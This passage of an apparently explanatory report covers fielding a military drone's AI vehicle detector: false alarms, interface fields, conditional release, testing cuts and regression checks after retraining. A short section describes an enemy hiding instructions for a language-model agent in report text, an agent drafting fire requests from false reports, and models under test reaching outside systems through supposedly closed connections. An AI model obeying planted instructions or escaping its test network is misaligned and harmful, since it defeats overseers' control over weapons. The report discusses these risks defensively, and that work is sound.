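false alarms. If the drone sends each one, the command post receives 36 well-formed but false reports an hour from a detector that is right about 99.9% of empty frames. To meet the limit of one false alarm per flight hour that the quality engineers might set, the rate would have to fall to one frame in 36,000, or about 0.003%.

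Suppose four real vehicles also pass during the hour, and the drone sends one report for each. A command post that ignores confidence values draws 40 identical symbols, 36 of them false. If each symbol stays on the map for half an hour, one drone keeps about 18 false symbols there at any time, and ten drones keep about 180. Soldiers will probably learn to ignore the symbols, including the real ones. If the software passes positions straight to the artillery, the guns may fire at empty fields.

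The drone could wait for three detections in a row before it sends a report. This would filter out brief false alarms, but a rock that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next 20, so the drone would still report it. Three false alarms in a row would therefore occur more often than the rate of about one frame in a billion expected if false alarms were independent.

A second drone may not help either. If two drones report a truck at the same spot, software at the command post might treat the second report as confirmation. But both drones run the same model weights, so both may mistake the same rock for a truck. A soldier with binoculars, or a different kind of sensor, would provide much better confirmation.

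### What the interface specification should add

The command post could handle these reports more sensibly if they contained more information. The specification should add at least the first three items in this table, and the fourth would also be useful.

| Addition | Example | What the command post could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, with a definition | 0.62, meaning that about 62% of such reports proved correct in tests | Draw a faint symbol and ask a soldier to look at the picture |
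| Model version | A short fingerprint of the weights file | Find every report from a version that later proves faulty, and recognise two reports from the same detector |
| Conditions of validity | Tested from 50 to 400 metres, without snow | Mark reports from outside these conditions |
| Human check | No person has confirmed the detection | Keep the report from reaching the artillery automatically |

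Confidence scores need a definition because one supplier's 0.9 may not mean the same as another's. The Department's instruction describes a net-ready environment as one where information has "a common format with a common meaning". A score without a definition has the common format but lacks the common meaning.

Suppose 30 of the 36 false reports and one of the four true ones have a confidence below 0.7. If the command post shows only reports at or above 0.7, it displays six false vehicles and three real ones. A third of the symbols are now correct instead of a tenth, but one truck is missing from the map. Showing the weaker reports as faint symbols would keep the truck on the map but make the screen more cluttered.

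The conditions of validity are harder to automate. The drone measures its altitude, but it may not be able to detect snow on the ground, so an operator would have to enter that before the flight.

Older receivers may ignore the new fields. Cursor on Target, a format that many military map displays read, has standard fields for an object's type, position and position error, and the time when a report becomes stale. A detector's confidence would have to go in an optional part of the message, which a display can skip without causing an error. The interoperability test should therefore include a report with low confidence and one from outside the tested conditions, and the testers should check what the operator sees.

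An Army directive that took effect on 24 August 2026 gives program offices a good occasion to ask for such fields. It requires contracts to include well-documented interfaces with defined inputs, outputs, formats and protocols (Edwards, 2026, *Dan Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces*). Edwards mentions no requirement for confidence values or model versions. The Army's acquisition chief has until late November to issue detailed guidance, which could add them, but a program office can write them into its own contract in the meantime.

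### Agents and connections that should be closed

The same directive lists Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data, among the protocols that programs may use. It followed Operation Jailbreak, an event at which 600 people from 50 companies opened up interfaces between Army systems. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the results would let the Army put "agentic solutions and AI into the loop" with soldiers, according to Federal News Network's *Army asks its vendors to ‘jailbreak’ their own systems* (2026). *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* (Danfelt, 2026) reports that engineers at the event connected chemical and nuclear warning software to an air defence command system, and that the Army planned to test such connections rigorously afterwards. Testing after connecting is fine in an experiment, but equipment in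 use should be tested first.

An agent is software in which a language model chooses what to do next, such as which database to search. Testers can check each command the agent may send, but the agent can combine commands in an order that nobody tested. It might read one of the drone's false reports, look up the nearest guns and draft a request to fire, with every message in the correct format. An enemy might also hide instructions for the agent in the text of a report. The program can reduce both risks by letting the agent read data but not send commands, and by requiring a soldier to approve anything that leads to action.

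These precautions work only if the agent has no other way out. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems through connections the developers had believed were closed. A developer presumably knows its own test network better than a brigade knows the inside of a drone it has bought, so a brigade could easily make the same mistake. A network diagram cannot rule out such connections, because it shows the ones the designers intended.

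A weakness of the Army's closed-loop exemption for small drones is that the memorandum defines a closed loop clearly but does not require anyone to test that the loop is closed. The joint test command's guide is more cautious and calls for "careful review" when a program claims that its system does not enter a network, especially if it is a sensor or an unmanned vehicle.

Testers could record all network traffic from the drone, its controller and its tablet for a week, including while soldiers charge the batteries, load maps and install updates. They could also try to reach an outside server from each device, and try again after every software update. Testing only during flights could miss the most likely opening, a soldier connecting the tablet to the base's wireless network to download new maps. The memorandum forbids such connections "before, during, or after operation", but the soldier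 may not know that, and the tablet will probably connect without a warning.

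## Deciding on release and repeating the review after a change

One official receives the results of all these checks, which will rarely all be good. The drone's detector might find 98% of vehicles in summer fields but only 68% in snow, and one paint pattern might hide most trucks. The official could refuse to release the drone, but the Army has long had ways to issue equipment that does not meet a requirement.

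### Four kinds of release

The U.S. Army's 2013 regulation offered four.

| Release | When the Army could use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The equipment met every requirement that applied | Only its stated operating limits |
| Conditional | The equipment missed one or more requirements | A set quantity, place and use; full release due within three years |
| Urgent | A unit that had deployed or was about to deploy needed it | A set quantity, place and use; missing security and interoperability certificates due within a year |
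| Training | Army schools needed it to write and teach courses | Schools and training sites only |

The urgent release required only a validated request, a summary of safety and health hazards, written acceptance by the commander who would receive the equipment and, where they applied, statements on airworthiness and bomb disposal. It did not require the software suitability statement, so soldiers could receive a detector without anyone signing for its quality. The Army prohibited programs from using this route to recover lost time or avoid the normal process. If the drone's brigade is not about to deploy, the nine-month deadline would not have qualified the drone for urgent release.

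A conditional release would have suited the drone better. It required a get-well plan that listed each shortfall with a temporary workaround, a correction date, the office that had raised it, and whether the program had money to fix it. That office had to accept the plan. The command receiving the equipment also had to accept it, in a statement signed by a general or a civilian of similar rank. A program needed approval from at least a colonel to postpone a correction. If the command rejected the new date, the Army could revoke the release and suspend the equipment.

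It is unclear how much of this survives in 2026. McCallum describes the July policy without mentioning kinds of release, get-well plans or the three-year limit, and the Army was then still revising Regulation 770-3. Some form of conditional release probably remains, because officials will still have to deal with useful but imperfect equipment. The drone team can protect itself by writing the 2013 rules for get-well plans into its Materiel Release Agreement.

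### A get-well plan for the drone

The 2013 regulation required a condition to be "identifiable, correctable, measurable" and tied to a stated requirement. The detector's weakness in snow fits this description fairly well. If the drone's requirements allow it to miss at most 10% of vehicles in each listed operating condition, a draft entry, again with invented numbers, could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
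|---|---|
| Condition | The detector missed 32 of 100 vehicles in snow; the limit is 10% |
| Workaround | In snow, a soldier watches the live video, and nobody treats an empty map as proof of an empty road |
| Correction date | 31 January, because the supplier cannot photograph new snow before November |
| Office that raised it | The engineers who sign the software quality statement |
| Funding | The program has paid for 5,000 snow images and two rounds of retraining |
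| Restriction | 300 drones, this brigade, reconnaissance only |
| Closing test | At most 14 misses among 200 vehicles in snow that the supplier has not seen, and no other condition over its limit |

The 2013 regulation did not require a test to close a condition. A program could close one once the functional authority agreed, and engineers in that office might have disagreed about what was good enough. A test with at most 14 misses in 200 trials would show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

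The correction date is also easy to get wrong. A team that releases the drone in May might promise a fix by September, before the next winter. But unless somebody already has suitable pictures, the supplier must wait for snow to get training data. The brigade will then have to use the workaround for the first part of the winter, and its commander should know this before signing.

### Weaknesses that nobody knows how to correct

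The painted truck is a harder case because the enemy can design a new pattern whenever the supplier retrains the detector against the old one. Published defences have a poor record, so nobody can promise to correct the general weakness within three years or give a single figure for it.

The team could write the condition narrowly, as "pattern A hides 58% of the trucks the drone would otherwise find". This is measurable and probably correctable, but soldiers who hear that the program has closed the condition may believe that paint can no longer hide trucks from the drone. The team should put the narrow condition in the get-well plan and the general weakness in the operating manual, where it should remain after the condition is closed.

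Under the 2013 regulation, a program could convert a conditional release into a full one when attempts to correct the condition had failed, the equipment met its safety requirements, and the release authority judged that the condition could not be eliminated. This makes sense for a vehicle that is slightly too wide for some old bridges, because everyone can see how wide it is. Users cannot see a detector's weakness to paint, and after the conversion it would no longer count as an open condition, just when the engineers had given up on fixing it. The Army should keep a list of such accepted weaknesses for as long as the drone is in service and give the list to every unit that receives the drone.

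Another conversion rule is riskier for learned components. Reviewers looked only at the conditions in the get-well plan when deciding whether to grant a full release. That is reasonable if a mechanic has replaced a leaking seal, since a new seal is unlikely to affect the radio. But the supplier will fix the snow problem by retraining the detector, which changes how it behaves in all conditions. Reviewers could confirm that it now works in snow and grant the full release without ever learning that it has become worse at something else.

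### Who makes the decision

The general who used to decide on release was in charge of maintaining the equipment and did not work for the program. The Portfolio Acquisition Executive, who decides now, is responsible for delivering the equipment. McCallum presents this as giving authority to the person already accountable for everything a release decision affects, who can therefore weigh risk, schedule and maintenance together. McCallum adds that equipment used to wait in administrative review for months, or get held up without senior leaders knowing.

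Without the drone, soldiers have to scout the road themselves, and some of them may die doing so. An official who is blamed for faulty equipment but not for late equipment has little reason to consider those deaths, and will tend to ask for one more test.

The executive answers for both delays and defects in fielded equipment, but delays usually become visible sooner. A late drone appears in this month's progress report, while a detector that fails in snow causes trouble next winter, perhaps under a different executive. If an enemy has learned to fool the detector, the failure may never be reported, because nobody sees the trucks it missed. An executive who honestly tries to balance the two risks will therefore probably give too much weight to delay. McCallum says the Army analysed the risks of transferring the authority, including coordination, readiness and sustainment, but does not mention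 the loss of a separate check.

A specialist's ability to insist on recording a shortfall may matter more than who signs the release. Under the 2013 regulation, the release authority could not approve a conditional release until the functional authority for each condition had accepted the plan to correct it. McCallum says the safety, test and sustainment offices help to agree on the evidence at the start, but he does not explain what happens if one of them objects at the end. If the executive can overrule the objection without leaving a record, most of the separate check is lost. Requiring the objection in writing, and sending it to the receiving commander before that commander accepts the drones, would preserve much of the check with little extra work.

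A program can run and certify its own interoperability tests, so the same chain of command may test a drone, certify it and release it.

### Cuts at the Department's test office

The Department has also reduced independent oversight from outside the services. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gives as its main reasons an internal review that found redundant functions, which no law required and which slowed the delivery of equipment, and expected savings of more than $300 million a year.

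The size of the cut depends on the starting figure used. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the office's staff at 94 before the order, including 82 civilians. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress that cites GAO's figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. Vacant posts could explain the difference. According to the same letter, the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

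GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The letter also quotes GAO's warning that soldiers could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". That would especially undermine conditional release, because a get-well plan can list only documented shortfalls. GAO made no formal recommendations. Congress had ordered a report on how the cuts affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

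The letter's signatories want the cuts reversed, so they are not neutral when they describe the cuts as a reckless purge. The letter's GAO figures are easier to trust because it gives page numbers. GAO's finding is about the office's capacity and the resulting risk, and the letter does not name a weapon that reached soldiers with a flaw because of the cuts.

The drone would probably not have been on DOT&E's list even before the cuts, because DOT&E concentrates on large programs. The Army Test and Evaluation Command would provide the drone's main independent testers. But DOT&E also writes the manual that requires evasion tests, and a smaller staff now has to overhaul it. Smaller programs could also learn from the faults described in DOT&E's public annual reports, but according to Senator Warren's office, none of those reports were still on the official website by 31 July 2026.

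### The January 2026 strategy

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race. It argues that commercial models are improving so quickly that soldiers should not depend on models that are months or years old, and that the Department should update its systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth concludes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

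The strategy lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the areas where the Department must eliminate "blockers". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Department would now treat such barriers as operational risks.

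There is a strong case for approving updates quickly when an enemy learns to evade a detector, because a quick update could be the best defence available. Suppose an enemy finds a paint pattern that hides trucks, and the supplier can retrain the detector in a week. If approval takes six months, the brigade will spend most of that time flying a detector that both sides know how to beat. But a rushed update can break something, so the program needs tests that take days instead of months.

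The 30-day target covers the large commercial models that the strategy calls frontier models, so it would not directly apply to a small detector trained for one drone. It also looks hard to meet. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that authorizations in all three services routinely take three to six months or longer, and that an Army authorization for an office network does not automatically cover use in the field. He objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He would prefer a standing certification route with different levels of assurance, which would let one service accept another's model by default.

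The board's position is also awkward because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sets it up, also makes policy on developmental testing, system safety and software assurance under the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01. One office can therefore write a test requirement and arrange for it to be waived. The evasion tests in Manual 5000.101 are departmental policy rather than law, so the board could presumably waive them for the drone. If it did, the release file should still list the missing tests as a shortfall, because the brigade would know as little about the detector's weakness to paint as if the tests had been skipped without permission.

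### When a change needed a new release

The program team will want to change the drone soon after release, if only to fix the snow problem. Under the 2013 regulation, a large software change needed a *software materiel release*, which was close to a repeat of the original review. It required 23 statements and certificates, and the equipment's release authority decided whether to approve it. A smaller change needed only a *software release*, which required 11 items and approval from a software engineering center.

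Table 4-4 of the regulation defined a large change. A change counted as large if it met any one of these criteria:

- It could add or remove an external interface.
- It altered more than 25% of the lines of source code, either at once or through smaller changes since the last software materiel release.
- It had a substantial effect on the system's architecture.
- It affected safety, suitability, supportability, maintainability or reliability, in the judgement of the functional authority.
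- It required new test equipment for users, or altered at least a quarter of the training course.
- It produced a version that could not exchange data with versions already in the field.

Program managers could tighten the 25% criterion for critical software, but no percentage of source lines would help with a detector. Suppose the drone has 40,000 lines of ordinary code and a 50-megabyte weights file, which holds about 12.5 million weights at four bytes each.

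| Change to the drone | Lines changed | Criterion that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A rewritten radio program | 12,000 | Source lines |
| A link to a second command system | 500 | Interface |
| A detection threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 1 | Judgement about suitability |
| A detector retrained on snow images | 0 | Judgement about suitability |

Retraining can replace all 12.5 million weights without changing a line of code, so it would normally need a new release only if the functional authority judged that it affected suitability or one of the other qualities in that criterion. This rule is circular because it requires the full set of tests only after the engineers decide that suitability is affected, which they can't tell until they have tested the retrained detector. A busy office could easily let through a new file with a note saying "improved snow performance" as a minor update.

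### Releasing weights as a dataset

One category of the smaller kind of release, the "database or dataset" release, might have made this even easier. It updated the software of equipment already in the field with new data. The Army presumably had maps and reference tables in mind, but a file containing only numbers, such as a model's weights, also fits the description quite well.

Before approving such a release, the software engineering center had to confirm that the program had resolved critical issues such as safety, spare parts, documentation, maintenance, interoperability and security controls. The regulation did not list accuracy, although it included other conditions that limit the equipment's use. This is probably adequate for a new map, but with new weights, accuracy is the main thing that could have changed.

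Table 4-6 listed the statements for each of the four types of software release: full, conditional, dataset and urgent. All four required a safety certification, the interoperability and security statements, and a final acceptance. The statements on software suitability and on quality and reliability applied to only three of the four. Full and conditional releases were almost certainly not exempt, so the exemption must have covered either dataset or urgent releases. If it covered datasets, a program could have replaced the whole detector without anyone signing a statement that the software was still fit for use. The program manager and the approving authority could also agree that a listed statement did not apply.

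These criteria are a poor guide to what the Army requires now. McCallum reports that the Army completely rewrote its software release policy after the 2023 pilot, and that the July 2026 policy covers all programs, but he does not say which changes need a new release. The drone team should specify those changes in its Materiel Release Agreement. A simple rule would be to assume that any new weights file, detection threshold or image preparation code affects suitability until a comparison with the previous version shows otherwise.

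### A retrained detector that is better on average

Suppose the supplier retrains the detector on snow images and tests both versions on the same 1,000 vehicles. The old version found 950 and the new one found 960. However, the new version missed 20 that the old one found, so it must have found 30 that the old one missed.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 930 | 20 |
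| Old version missed it | 30 | 20 |

The first thing to notice is that the overall improvement may be luck. Only the 50 vehicles on which the versions disagree tell them apart. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five. A 95% confidence interval for the improvement is roughly

$$\frac{30-20}{1{,}000} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{30+20}}{1{,}000} \approx 1.0 \pm 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

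So the new version could even be slightly worse overall. Breaking the results down by condition shows much more.

| Condition | Vehicles | Old version found | New version found | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 68 | 94 | 28 | 2 |
| Summer, at the edge of a wood | 50 | 48 | 33 | 0 | 15 |
| Summer, elsewhere | 850 | 834 | 833 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 960 | 30 | 20 |

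Retraining reduced the miss rate in snow from 32% to 6%, as intended, but the miss rate at the edge of a wood rose from 4% to 34%. Perhaps the new pictures contained many dark trees against snow with no vehicles near them, and the network learned to ignore dark shapes beside trees. Chance is unlikely to explain either change. If the two versions were equally good near woods, one version would be right in all 15 disagreements only about once in 16,000 times.

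The edge of a wood may be the worst place for a reconnaissance drone to fail, because vehicles hide there. A reviewer who checked only the totals or only the snow results would miss this problem and approve the new version. The new errors are also more dangerous than the same number of old ones. After a few months, soldiers know roughly where the detector fails and look more carefully there, but nobody has warned them about the woods.

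A brigade in the far north in January may still be better off with the update, but a brigade in wooded country in July should keep the old version. The supplier could also retrain with more summer woodland data and probably keep most of the benefits of both versions. Any of these options is better than sending the new file to every drone because the overall result rose from 950 to 960.

### A procedure for the repeat review

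Most of the original review does not need repeating after a retraining, because the radio, the position calculation and the airframe have not changed. The checks that depend on the weights do need repeating, and the team could do them in this order.

1. *Run both versions on a fixed regression set.* This is a collection of test images that the team reuses for every update. It should cover every listed condition and include every fault that soldiers have reported. Both versions should run on the drone's own computer.
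2. *Compare the versions image by image within each condition.* The team should choose the conditions beforehand. If it searches through hundreds of combinations afterwards, some will look worse by chance.
3. *Apply agreed limits on new errors.* For example, the new version may lose at most 3% of the vehicles that the old one found in any condition, and must still meet every original limit.
4. *Repeat the attacks and the confidence check.* Testers design new paint patterns for the new weights and measure again how often a report with a given confidence is correct.
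5. *Install the update on a few drones first.* Twenty drones could use it for two weeks while the rest keep the old version.
6. *Keep the old version ready.* Operators need a tested way to return to it.

The limit on new errors cannot be zero, because retraining with only a different random seed also changes some answers. The supplier can retrain this way once to measure how much change is unavoidable. If 12 of the 950 correct answers become wrong by chance alone, a limit of five would block even good updates.

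A regression set also becomes less useful over time. Each time the supplier learns which images caused a failure, it will be tempted to train on them or on very similar ones, and the set will gradually stop measuring how the detector handles new scenes. The testers can describe the problem ("trucks beside trees, in summer") without sharing the images. They should also replace some of the set after each update but keep a core of images so that they can compare results over several years.

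The confidence check is easy to forget because new weights change neither the message format nor the command post's software. With the old weights, perhaps 70% of reports marked 0.7 were correct, while with the new ones it might be 55%. A command post that hides reports below 0.7 would then show more false vehicles. The training records also need an update, because the new pictures may have come from a source that an enemy could influence.

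Rollback also needs planning. The Department of War requires programs to address rollback and recovery for their software. Sending the old weights to all 300 drones again over the slow radio link would take more than a day, so it makes sense to keep the old file on each drone and switch with a short command. The drone must check who sent that command, because an enemy with a paint pattern that beats the old detector would want to switch the drones back to it. The older weights may also need the older threshold and image preparation code, so the drone should store and restore all three together.

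### Continuous authorization

A program that updates its software every week can't wait months for each approval. Under a *continuous authorization*, the authorizing official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software, so new versions can go into use without separate approval. Lugo and Davis describe it as one of the procedures meant to help military software keep up with changing needs.

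The team's automated pipeline, the sequence of programs that builds, checks and delivers each version, runs most of the repeat checks after a change. A new weights file would pass an ordinary set of checks because its signature is valid, it contains no known vulnerability, and the detector starts up normally, but the detector may still miss a third of the vehicles beside woods.

The remedy is to make the regression comparison one of the automatic checks, so that the pipeline blocks any version that exceeds the limits on new errors. The comparison can run overnight on a set of recorded images, so it would add very little delay. It could also make reviews stricter than they are now, because an automatic check runs for every update, including one that arrives just before an exercise. The authorizing official should approve the images and the limits as part of the authorization, and the developers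 should not be able to change either on their own.

Some checks cannot be automated and still need people outdoors, such as painting a truck and flying the drone over it. Under the Instruction, automation likewise supplies only part of the evidence for cyber security, and programs must still hold periodic independent government tests. The drone team could add a few flights over newly painted vehicles to each of these tests.

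### Monitoring the detector in use

Paragraph 3.6.e of the Instruction requires more than the usual security monitoring. For each "AI-enabled capability", military organisations must identify the risks of its particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, and verify before deployment that it meets them. They must then ensure continuous monitoring of the benchmarks while the capability is in operation. The phrase "in operation" fits a detector on a drone at least as well as a coding assistant, although the section focuses on programmers' tools.

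This is probably the most useful sentence in the Instruction for the drone, but it leaves the program to work out the hard part, which is counting the vehicles the drone misses. The drone cannot count these itself, so someone has to watch a sample of the video without seeing the detector's reports, mark the vehicles, and compare the marks with the reports.

Suppose the brigade does this every month until the viewers have found 100 vehicles, which takes 25 hours of video if four pass in an hour. A detector that still finds 95% of vehicles will miss about five of the 100, and the team could set an alarm at ten misses. If the detection rate has dropped to 85%, the alarm will go off about 94% of the time. If nothing has changed, there is still a 3% chance of a false alarm each month, or nearly 30% over a year, so the team should respond to a first alarm by taking a second sample.

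A sample of 100 vehicles can hide a problem in one condition, just as the sample of 960 did. The viewers should therefore record the season, terrain and vehicle type, and combine several months of results for the rarer conditions. They could also watch for changes in the camera's images, such as those caused by the first snowfall, a replacement lens or a new type of enemy vehicle, and check the detector without waiting for its miss rate to rise.

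The Instruction sets no frequency for the checks and no consequence for a bad result, and Lugo and Davis found little guidance elsewhere on when a program should retrain. The Materiel Release Agreement can set both. For example, it could require the brigade to go back to watching the live video after a confirmed alarm, and give the supplier 30 days to find the cause. The 2013 regulation also contains a rule worth keeping. The Army could extend a conditional release to more units only if its listed conditions had improved or stayed the same. If they had worsened, the program had to apply for a new conditional release. Monthly figures from the first brigade would give the official evidence for that decision before a second brigade received the drone.
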